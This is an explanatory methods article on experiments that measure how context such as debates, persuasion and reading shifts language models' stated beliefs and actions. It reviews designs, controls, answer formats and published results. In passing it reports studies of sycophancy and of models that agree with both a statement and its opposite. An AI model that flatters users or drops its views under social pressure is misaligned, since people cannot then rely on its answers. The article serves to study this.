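# Designing information-treatment experiments to measure how context shifts language model beliefs

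## What an information-treatment experiment is, and what changes when the subject is a language model

An information-treatment experiment measures how much a piece of information changes what people say they believe. The researcher asks a group of people a question, gives a randomly chosen part of the group a relevant fact or text, asks everybody again, and compares those who got the information with those who did not. Economists and political scientists have used the method on subjects from inflation to vaccination. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models. A model's answer depends on its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation and documents. Changing the context may therefore change the answer. Experimenters often report the size of that change as a single figure, such as a 50% shift in the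 model's beliefs. Whether the figure really measures a shift in beliefs depends on the experiment's design.

### The design with people

*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews how economists build information-treatment experiments. A recurring example, used in several experiments, is the share of immigrants in the US population. The researcher first asks each respondent to guess the share. This guess is the prior. The researcher then tells a randomly chosen group that the share is 12%, which is the information treatment. Afterwards everyone guesses again, and the second guess is the posterior. Respondents who were given no information between the two guesses form a pure control group.

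People change their answers even when nobody tells them anything. They may think harder the second time, as Haaland and colleagues point out, or they may have mistyped the first time. Suppose the treated respondents' average guess falls from 25% to 15%, while the control group's falls from 25% to 22%. Three points of the treated group's ten-point drop would have happened without the information, so the information accounts for seven.

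Knowing the priors also lets the researcher analyse overestimators and underestimators separately. A respondent who guessed 25% should lower their estimate on seeing the true figure, and one who guessed 5% should raise it. These changes cancel out when the two groups are averaged together, so a text can appear to have no effect even if it changed nearly everyone's estimate.

### Running the same subject twice

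Statisticians describe this logic in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the answer a respondent would give with the text, and Y(0) is the answer they would give at the same moment without it. The effect of the text on that respondent is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these answers can be observed, and *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) calls the other "permanently missing". The respondent's prior cannot replace a missing Y(0), because they gave it earlier and might have changed their answer even without the text. Random assignment solves this problem only for groups. With enough people, the treated and control groups are alike on average, so the control group's answers can stand in for those the treated group would have given without the text.

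Unlike a human subject, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone switches on a memory feature. The researcher can therefore ask the model a question with the text in its context, then ask the same question without the text in a new conversation. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues formally that running a different prompt is enough to find out what the model might have answered to it.

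Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, put this to work at the Bank of England. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, imitate respondents to the Bank's household survey on inflation, with and without recent price figures in the prompt. For an imitated respondent *i* with characteristics *x*ᵢ (age, income, region and so on), they define the effect as

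τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ)

where *g* is the model's answer as a number and *t* records whether the prompt contained the price figures. No survey of people can compute this for an individual. With randomness in the model's output set to its minimum, perceived inflation averaged 3.18% without the figures and 10.76% with them, an effect of 7.58 points. Anesti and colleagues conclude that such an analysis does not need the potential outcomes framework. It seems more accurate to say that the framework still defines the quantity, and that the researcher can now observe both halves of it. They also had to decide what "without" means. They could leave the price figures out or replace them with long-run averages, and these are different comparisons.

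Resetting the subject removes the risk that one group happens to contain more stubborn or better-informed people than the other. It also keeps the first measurement from affecting the second. A person who has just stated a prior may stick to it to be consistent, and models show something similar when their earlier answer stays in the conversation. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared the probability a model gave to an option before and after the transcript contained the model's own answer. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the probability rose from 45.9% to 93.0%, which Qian attributes to the model's having stated an answer at all. A researcher can avoid this by collecting the prior in one conversation and the posterior in another that contains nothing from the first.

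Even after a reset, an identical prompt can produce different answers, because models normally pick their words partly by chance. Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, whatever it has just read. If it is asked once before a text and once after, the two answers will differ with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, even though the text had no effect. The solution is to ask many times in each condition and compare how often the model chooses each option. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) did this with twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, first in a clean conversation and then after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Every condition ran ten times. The earlier verdicts moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average.

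The measured effect also depends on the choice of questions. In Temkit's data, the standardised effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied in the clean condition as on items where they never did. With the same model and treatment, a test made up of the first kind of item will therefore show more movement than a test made up of the second.

Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning, and a reset does not separate the effects of the two. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

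### What counts as a belief

An experiment on a model's beliefs needs a definition of belief that a test can apply. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a stated belief as a response *y* to a question *x* about what the model believes. The experimenter studies the distribution of these responses, *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *c* is the context that has built up before the question. A belief shift is the change from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), where the context contains only the question, to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

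Suppose a model is asked whether it supports a ban on single-use plastics. It answers yes in nine runs out of ten when the context is empty and in six out of ten after reading a political essay, so its stated belief has moved from about 0.9 to about 0.6. This definition does not depend on whether anything inside the model corresponds to holding a view. Geng and colleagues also record what a model does when it must choose an action, which may not match what it says.

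### The claim: shifts of 54.7% and 27.2%

The experiment by Geng and colleagues has three stages. The model answers a question, carries out a task that fills its context with text, and then answers the same question again. There are four kinds of task:

- In **debate**, two models take opposite sides and argue, each free to use any persuasive strategy.
- In **persuasion**, one model tries to change the other's mind over ten rounds with a single assigned technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.
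- In **reading**, the model works through political writing of up to 80,000 words and summarises it.
- In **research**, the model searches the web for material on the same writings and takes notes.

The debate and persuasion tests used 30 safety queries (requests that a model might reasonably refuse) and 30 moral dilemmas, each run three times for every pair of models. The reading and research tests used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, and 14 political and historical topics, half conservative-leaning and half progressive-leaning. On each question the model had to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that shifted. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of supplying facts.

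| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The two headline numbers are GPT-5's 54.7% after ten rounds of debate and Grok 4's 27.2% after reading texts from the opposing political side. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, mistakenly describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the conservative texts. The texts were in the model's context, and its parameters did not change.

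All six models date from 2025, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. In the closest test, Qian had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling (from Thinking Machines) debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The models ended with the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons. However, the debates were shorter than in the earlier experiment, and the models mostly agreed with one another at the start. Qian therefore also ran a version in which one model was secretly instructed to oppose its partner. The partner changed its option in 7.7% of those cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates ran without that instruction, a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

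*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) suggests the opposite. Across 289 five-turn conversations with ten models, the model's verdict stayed the same from the first turn to the last in only 31.5%. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, which counted a model as having changed if it began by declining to take a side and ended by agreeing with the claim. This happened in 26.6% of the conversations. These studies are not enough to conclude whether newer models are steadier than GPT-5.

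### What stands behind such a figure

Geng and colleagues measure shifts, including the 54.7%, by comparing each model's final answer with its own first answer. They describe no pure control for their main experiment, in which the model is asked again after no task at all, so the percentages include any switching that would have occurred anyway. The significance tests in the paper's main text compare models and persuasion techniques with one another. AIhub's summary cites significance tests as a sign that the shifts are more than noise, but two models can differ significantly in how often their answers change even if the text caused none of the changes.

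As a rough bound, if a model picks one of two options with an unchanging probability *p*, two independent answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Chance alone therefore cannot explain GPT-5's 72.7% under persuasion, and it could come close to 54.7% only if GPT-5 were about equally likely to pick either option on almost every question. Something in the debates surely moved the answers. The bound does not rule out chance for the reading figures. A model that chose the same option 93% of the time would show a 13% "shift" when asked twice, about what GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show after reading.

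The size of the shift also depends on how it is measured. For the same debates, Geng and colleagues recorded both the models' two-way choices and their ratings of agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5's ratings moved by an average of 29.2 points after debate. A percentage of changed answers counts movement in every direction, so it can be larger than the net shift. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers to the political questions, but the share of conservative answers, initially 21.6%, rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. This net movement follows the politics of the text, so it is better evidence of a real effect than the 13.5%, though the effect it indicates is smaller.

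Finally, the figure depends on which questions were asked. For the debates, Geng and colleagues picked cases on which the models disagreed, such as safety queries that one model answered and another refused. This is a sensible way to start a debate, but it probably selects questions on which answers move easily. The political results show how much the choice of questions can matter. Grok 4's 27.2% is an average over all 51 questions, but in a follow-up with ten of the survey topics and three conservative texts, its answers shifted in 83 to 90% of cases, even after the experimenters had blanked out the sentences most relevant to each topic.

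## Asking a model what it believes, before and after

The same treatment text can produce different measured belief shifts, depending on the form in which the model answers as well as on the questions. One of the dilemmas used by Geng and colleagues concerns a street artists' collective that plans a loud performance in a public square but does not yet have city permits for amplified sound and projections. A researcher could ask a model to pick a side, to rate its agreement, or to state how likely the performance is to cause an accident. The researcher could also record the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or give the model the role of a city official and see what it decides.

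### Picking a side

In a forced choice, the model sees two statements and must pick the one it agrees with more. Geng and colleagues' prompt told models to give a reason first, not to hedge, and to end with a single letter. The answer is easy to score, but it shows only which statement the model prefers, not how strongly. A small shift in view can flip the answer if the model was nearly undecided, while a much larger shift leaves it unchanged if the model started far enough to one side. Repeating the question helps only partly, because a model with a weak but steady preference may give the same answer in every run.

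The labels on answer options can change which option a model chooses. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. If the labels or the order of the options differ between the prior and the posterior, their effect will look like a shift in belief. Keeping them fixed prevents this, but the answers may still lean towards whichever option comes first. A better design runs every item in both orders and with several sets of labels, then averages the results. Lin notes that averaging removes the bias only to the extent that the format effects are symmetrical.

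Models sometimes refuse to choose, and dropping the refusals can create a shift where there was none. Suppose a model supports the performance in 60 runs out of 100 and opposes it in 40. After the treatment text, it refuses in 20 of the runs in which it would have opposed the performance, and nothing else changes. Support among the remaining 80 answers is now 75%, an apparent rise of 15 points, although no answer switched sides. Reporting refusals as a third kind of answer is safer. Rewording the question can also prevent some refusals. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4 would not commit when asked whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know.

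### Rating agreement from 0 to 100

Ratings pick up movement that stays on one side of the midpoint. On the scale used by Geng and colleagues, 0 meant complete agreement with the opposing statement, 50 a neutral position, and 100 complete agreement with the supporting statement. They counted movement away from the model's initial side as positive. For a first rating *y*₀ and a second rating *y*₁,

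shift = *y*₁ − *y*₀ if *y*₀ < 50, and *y*₀ − *y*₁ if *y*₀ > 50.

A fall from 80 to 45 therefore counts as 35, and a rise from 80 to 90 counts as −10. A first rating of exactly 50 is on neither side, so the formula leaves the change undefined. The average can also be positive by chance, because an unusually extreme first rating tends to be followed by a milder one.

Ratings and forced choices can rank the same treatments differently. Of the five persuasion techniques tried on GPT-5, supplying facts changed the most forced choices (72.7%). Appealing to values changed the fewest (60.8%) but moved ratings the furthest, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for facts. Chance may explain part of these differences.

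A rating of 70 can also mean different things for different models, because they may use the numbers between "neutral" and "agree" differently. Haaland and colleagues point out a similar problem with people, whose answers are hard to compare because they interpret verbal labels such as "very high" differently. Some models also agree with almost any statement. Lin reports that some endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Researchers can detect this by including a reversed version of each statement.

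Rounding is another problem. If a model answers only in multiples of ten, a text that should move it by three points will appear to move it by ten or not at all. Haaland and colleagues suggest giving people reference values, such as the national debt in earlier years, which reduces both rounding and the spread of estimates. For a model, reference values are extra context that could affect the answer, so every condition has to include the same ones.

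### Stating a probability

A probability has a definite meaning if the question is about something that will turn out to be true or false. "Will the performance cause an accident?" is such a question, but "Should the city allow it?" doesn't have a probability, at least not in the same sense. The researcher can also compare a stated probability with the outcome and with the answer the evidence supports.

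Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how much a single stated probability reveals. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. On each case they put 16 questions to nine models. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rougher judgement of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision. They then fitted a statistical model in which all the answers on a case depend on one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision,

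logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), β is positive, and α and β are estimated separately for each question. A higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely, but the point at which "yes" becomes the more likely answer can differ from question to question.

For the most capable models, one number per case predicted the answers well. The stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the other questions combined. In weaker models it had much less, and their decisions also depended more on wording. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision described in terms of probabilities or how bad errors would be. Smolin and Wilder point out that avoiding bets could be sensible risk aversion, in which case the bet measures something besides belief.

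Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could extract an answer to each of the 16 questions. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta. As with refusals, a treatment that affects which answers can be extracted also changes which cases are in the sample.

Before treating stated probabilities as priors and posteriors, a researcher can check whether they obey the laws of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls this a prerequisite and tests it with questions about future events. An event should have the same probability however the question describes it. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. A broad event, such as rain this week, should be at least as likely as a narrower one within it, such as rain on Tuesday. Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite.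 If the researcher asks about the event first and its opposite later, and subtracts the second answer from 100%, the belief appears to fall from 70% to 50% without any treatment.

### Answers at the top of the scale

A belief that is already near 100% has almost no room to rise. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, ran into this when they repeated experiments from 2019 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. In one scenario, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimated the chance that each was the pilot, learned that one of them had recently spoken to air traffic control, and estimated again. It also estimated how many pilots and how many flight attendants speak to air traffic control. These estimates determine what the second answer should be, because Bayes'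 rule says that

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the share of pilots who speak to air traffic control divided by the share of flight attendants who do. If a model puts the second share at zero, the ratio is infinite and the posterior must be 100%, whatever the prior was.

The likelihood ratio was infinite in 99.0% of GPT-4o's trials and 95.6% of Claude's, and 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3% of Claude's were at or above 95%. People had allowed for a few exceptions in a similar scenario about doctors and nurses, so their answers varied more. Vitali and Banaji had planned to compare averages but switched to rank-based tests because the models' answers were so bunched together. Such data can show that the models updated in the right direction, but they show little about how much stronger or weaker evidence would have moved them.

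Percentages also understate movement near 100%. Going from 95% to 99% raises the odds about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. The same rise from a starting point of 50% would take the model to about 84%. Analysing the logarithm of the odds makes these changes comparable, but it fails when the answer is exactly 0% or 100%. It is more reliable to test the items without any treatment first and keep those on which the model's answer has room to move in both directions. The measured effect then applies only to questions on which the model starts out uncertain.

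### Spreading probability over several ranges

When the answer is a quantity, such as next year's inflation, a single estimate doesn't show how certain the model is. The researcher can instead ask the model to divide 100% among several ranges. Suppose it first gives 25% each to inflation of 0–2%, 2–4%, 4–6% and 6–8%. After reading a central bank's forecast, it gives 50% each to the two middle ranges. The forecast has halved the span of outcomes that the model treats as possible. A question asking for one number would probably have shown no effect, because the average is 4% both times if each range counts at its midpoint.

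Asking for a distribution also avoids ambiguity about what a single estimate means. Haaland and colleagues explain that researchers often take a person's estimate to be the average of the possibilities they have in mind, when it may be the middle one or the most likely one. With a distribution, though, people's answers depend on how the researcher divides up the ranges. Splitting "above 6%" into three ranges may lead people to assign more probability to high inflation. The same could happen with models, so the ranges should stay the same throughout. A simpler alternative is to ask for one number and then ask how confident the model is in it.

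### Reading the probabilities behind the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the possible answers are "A" and "B", the researcher can read their probabilities directly, without asking the same question a hundred times and counting. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used this method on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They calculated the confidence in option *i* as

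confidenceᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ/τ)

where *x*ᵢ is the model's score for that option and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter τ makes the probabilities more or less extreme. They set it to 3.3, the value at which Gemma's confidence best matched how often it was right.

The choice of τ affects the measured shift. Suppose the score for "A" is 4 points above the score for "B". The probability of "A" is 98% with τ = 1 and 77% with τ = 3.3. If a text removes the gap, both probabilities fall to 50%, so the measured shift is 48 percentage points with τ = 1 and 27 with τ = 3.3.

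The method's results can also fail to match what the model writes. Many answers begin with a phrase such as "My answer is" or with the start of a refusal, so the first token may not be a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that first-token scoring assigned an answer to each of 895 questions about moral scenarios, even though one model had refused them all. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresented the written answers of chat models, especially on sensitive topics. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which Kumaran and colleagues used. The researcher supplies the opening words of the answer and reads the probabilities after them. This doesn't help when the developer keeps the scores private. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, could not obtain any for OpenAI's o1-preview.

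Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities are better than stated ones. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which stated probabilities were often better calibrated in chat models. The answer may well depend on the model. For measuring a shift, the difference between the two scales matters more. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both on GPT-5.2 with 30 difficult science questions. The trends were similar, but the main coefficient it estimated was about 1.06 with stated probabilities and 0.80 with token probabilities. A prior measured one way and a posterior measured the other could therefore differ even if the model's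 belief hadn't changed.

### Choosing an action

Geng and colleagues also measured beliefs through actions. In some tests the model said what it would do in a situation. In others it used software tools to complete a task, such as approving or denying applications at a border checkpoint. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which of two positions the action reflected. These tests come closer to how a model behaves as an agent, and they do not ask directly about the belief being tested.

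But an action can have several causes. In one border case, the applicant had no documents, the model denied entry, and GPT-5-mini coded this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official who favoured looser controls might have done the same, because the existing rules required a visa. The street performance question offered three decisions (allow the performance, scale it down, or halt it), but the judge had only two labels, for and against. In the published example, the model allowed the performance with a cap on noise, fixed hours, a crowd buffer and a provision for stepping in if the artists broke the conditions, and the judge coded this as support.

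These are questions of construct validity, which Lin defines as the accumulated evidence for reading a score in a particular way. To read a denial at the border as a belief about immigration, a researcher should show that the decision changes when the stated belief changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Lin adds that a measure must be reliable before it can be valid. If a measure gives different results each time under the same conditions, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the maximum correlation is about 0.63.

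### The same conversation or a fresh copy

Whatever the format, the researcher must decide where to ask for the prior. Asking in the same conversation, as surveys of people do, gives an answer before and after the treatment in the same run. Asking for the prior first seems to do little harm with people, since Haaland and colleagues cite two studies which found that it had little or no effect on how much respondents later updated.

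A model can be much less likely to change its answer when the prompt shows the answer it gave first. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it the answer and stated accuracy of a second, fictitious model. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%.

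The experiment also included a condition with blank advice, in which Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, the published averages imply that Gemma changed it about 12% of the time, because of chance and small differences in the prompt. If we subtract these baselines, the contradictory advice changed about 39% of answers when the first answer was visible and about 73%, nearly twice as many, when it was hidden.

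Gemma wasn't simply copying the displayed answer. In another test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when it was Gemma's own. Gemma seems to treat the displayed answer as evidence but give it too much weight. The models in this study are old, but Qian's debates with Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, showed a similar jump in confidence after the model stated an answer.

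A question can influence a model's answers to later questions, even those on a different topic. In the doctor-and-nurse scenario, Vitali and Banaji varied whether Claude estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery before or after its other answers. All 210 of its posteriors were 100% when the estimates came first, while the median posterior was 95% when they came last.

Asking a fresh copy of the model for the prior avoids all this, but the prior then describes the population of runs. Suppose a model supports the street performance in six of ten fresh runs without the treatment text, and in eight of ten other runs with it. The average effect is 20 percentage points. The experimenter cannot tell which runs the text changed, or whether it also pushed some of them the other way, because no run appears in both groups. Pairing the runs at random and counting the pairs that disagree would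 not help, since many would disagree by chance.

This matters more when a model reasons before answering. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A run that has already reasoned to one view may therefore have a different prior from the average fresh copy.

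The branching in that experiment suggests a way to measure the prior in an individual run without anchoring the model's later answers. The researcher copies the conversation just before the treatment, asks the copy for its belief, and discards the copy. The original continues with no record of the question, which is impossible with a person. The method works only if the copy contains everything that shaped the run, including any reasoning. The researcher also has to repeat the question several times to average out random variation in the answers. When nothing precedes the treatment, the copy is the same as a new conversation.

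The same-conversation prior is still sometimes the right one. When a user asks a chatbot for its opinion and then argues with it, the model's first answer is in the context. Researchers studying such users should keep that answer in the context and report that their result applies to models that have already given an answer.

### Changing the question between prior and posterior

Repeating an identical question can confuse people who have received no information in between. Haaland and colleagues mention that economists have addressed this by asking for the posterior in a different format or by asking about a related belief. A fresh copy of a model does not have the first question in its context, so this reason for changing the format does not apply, and changing it has a drawback.

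Suppose a weaker model puts the chance of an accident at 40%. After the treatment text, the researcher offers it a bet that wins two points if there is an accident and loses one point if there is not. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 33%. The model may decline because it needs better odds before it accepts a bet, as several of the weaker models tested by Smolin and Wilder did, but its belief would then seem to have fallen below 33%. A control group that also goes from stating a probability to being offered a bet will show the same false drop, so comparing the two groups can remove it. This works only if the treatment text does not also change how the model responds to bets.

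Asking in several formats at once can reduce measurement error. Each answer can be modeled as the belief plus an error, *Xₖ* = *b* + *eₖ*. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging *n* answers divides the typical error by √*n*, so four questions halve it. Haaland and colleagues recommend measuring an important belief in three ways, with a verbal scale, a single number and a set of probabilities. The researcher can put these answers on one scale by fitting a model like the one Smolin and Wilder use, in which every answer reflects a single hidden belief.

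Multiple measures also help when the researcher wants to relate the belief to something else, such as relating a model's inflation expectations to how much it advises people to save. Measurement error in the belief makes this relationship look weaker than it is. With two measures *X*₁ and *X*₂ and an outcome *Y*, the ratio cov(*Y*, *X*₂)/cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) corrects for this, because independent errors do not contribute to either covariance.

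Neither method removes an error that all the measures share. If every question puts the supporting statement first, and the model tends to choose whatever comes first, the average will be biased towards that statement. The formats therefore need to differ in the features most likely to cause bias. Extra questions tire people and leave more surveys unfinished, but a researcher can put each question to a new copy of a model, so adding questions mainly takes more computing time.

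### Whose belief the answer expresses

In many experiments, researchers tell the model to answer as a persona, which is a description of somebody else, such as a 45-year-old Californian with a college degree. The answer is the model's guess about what such a person would say. If a text changes the answer, the experiment has measured the model's prediction of how the text would affect that person. The model's answer to the same question in its own voice might not change, or might change in the opposite direction.

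A text can change a model's prediction for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Lin describes a study by Gui and Toubia in which a model predicted whether customers would buy a product at various prices. At first, the model implausibly predicted that customers were more likely to buy at higher prices. It had apparently inferred from a high price that competitors also charged more. Similarly, if a prompt mentions that the Californian has just read an article against gun control, the model may infer something about the sort of person who reads such articles.

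Researchers can check whether the predictions are accurate only by comparing them with real people's responses. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, using 391 participants in the United Kingdom. For universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, each participant rated a position on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it, and rated it again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from a description of their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

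When the description included the participant's real first rating, five of the six models predicted the second rating without significant bias towards one side. Average bias is a weak test, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 points, but its prediction for an individual was typically off by 0.82 points. All the models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost uncorrelated with the participants' rankings.

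When the models also had to guess the first rating, all six failed. They chose extreme positions too rarely, and their predictions of the second rating then differed systematically from the real ones. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. An experiment that measures how a text shifts the opinions of invented personas lacks the information that mattered most in this study, the person's initial opinion.

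Asking a model directly requires no human data, because the claim is only about the model. Even then, the answer describes the model only in a particular setting. A system prompt that describes it as a cautious medical assistant may change its answers much as a persona would, so the experimenter has to hold the instructions constant and report them.

### When statements and actions disagree

Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs and their actions often shifted by different amounts. The table gives the percentage of each that changed after persuasion by facts and after reading political texts.

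| Model | Persuasion: statements | Persuasion: actions | Reading: statements | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

They also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

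Geng and colleagues interpret this as a partial misalignment between belief and behaviour. In their view, statements reflect the model's internal representations, while actions also depend on task demands and safety constraints. On this reading, GPT-5's stated beliefs change more often than its behaviour does, and the reverse is true of Claude. But the experiment recorded only outputs, so it cannot show that statements reflect internal representations more closely than actions do.

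The two tests may also measure different things. The statements came from a choice between two options, and the actions from a freer response that another model had to interpret. The action figures barely depended on the type of persuasion. For GPT-5 they stayed between 40.0% and 43.9% across debate and all five techniques, while the statement figures ranged from 54.7% to 72.7%. One would expect a steady rate if much of the change in actions were ordinary variation between runs. A model that chose the same action 68% of the time would appear to change it in about 43% of cases without any persuasion.

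Chance cannot easily explain why actions changed more often in longer conversations, unless long conversations also make models more erratic. One possible explanation is that a model needs a firmer belief to act than to pick a statement, so a gradual change of belief would appear in its statements before its actions. This fits GPT-5 well, but it fits Claude less well because Claude's actions changed more often than its statements.

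We can't tell from these percentages how often a model acted against its stated belief. If both of GPT-5's figures cover the same cases, the statement and the action could both have changed in anywhere from 16% to 43.3% of them. Smolin and Wilder found evidence that a model's statements and actions can agree. The decisions of the strongest models they tested were highly predictable from their stated probabilities when both concerned the same event, but no one had first spent ten rounds trying to persuade those models.

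The data therefore suggest only that persuasion affects the two measures differently and probably affects both. To test whether models say one thing and do another, a researcher could copy the conversation after every round and ask one copy for its opinion and another for its decision, giving both the same two options. Repeating this with conversations on an unrelated subject would show how often the opinion and the decision differ without persuasion on the topic.

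## Choosing the treatment text and the texts to compare it with

After settling how to ask about a belief, a researcher has to choose a treatment text and what the comparison group reads instead, if anything. The choice of comparison can change the sign of the result. In an inflation experiment described below, the same treatment lowered the forecasts of Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, by 0.61 percentage points compared with no text, but raised them by 0.14 points compared with a fact about population growth.

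### Facts the model does not already have

If a researcher gives a model a fact and its answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the fact or already known it. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, met this problem when they had GPT-4.1 answer an inflation survey as 200 American households. They told some of the simulated households the recent inflation rate, some the Federal Reserve's forecast, and some its 2% inflation target. People respond less to such information when inflation is high. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern with the rate and the forecast, but only weakly with the target. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the target, which hasn't changed since the Federal Reserve announced it in 2012.

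A change in the answer is also harder to interpret when the text isn't new to the model. The books that Geng and colleagues gave their models included Marx's *Capital* and Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, whose arguments were almost certainly in the training data. If an answer changes after such a book, the model has probably given more weight to arguments it could already have produced. This matters if the claim is that the model learns from evidence, but not if the claim is only that context changes answers.

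Researchers can easily check whether a treatment text would be news to the model by asking a fresh copy of the model for the fact. If the text gives the share of immigrants as 12% and the fresh copy already answers 12% or 13%, the text gives the model very little new information.

The most direct way to get facts that are new to a model is to use events from after its training. Anesti and colleagues did this in the Bank of England study. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation, so price figures from the surge were new to it. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against relying on published cutoff dates, because developers provide them to tell users when answers may become unreliable and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the main training data and leave out user feedback collected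 afterwards, and the actual cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer hasn't since added newer information to the system prompt and the researcher has switched off web search.

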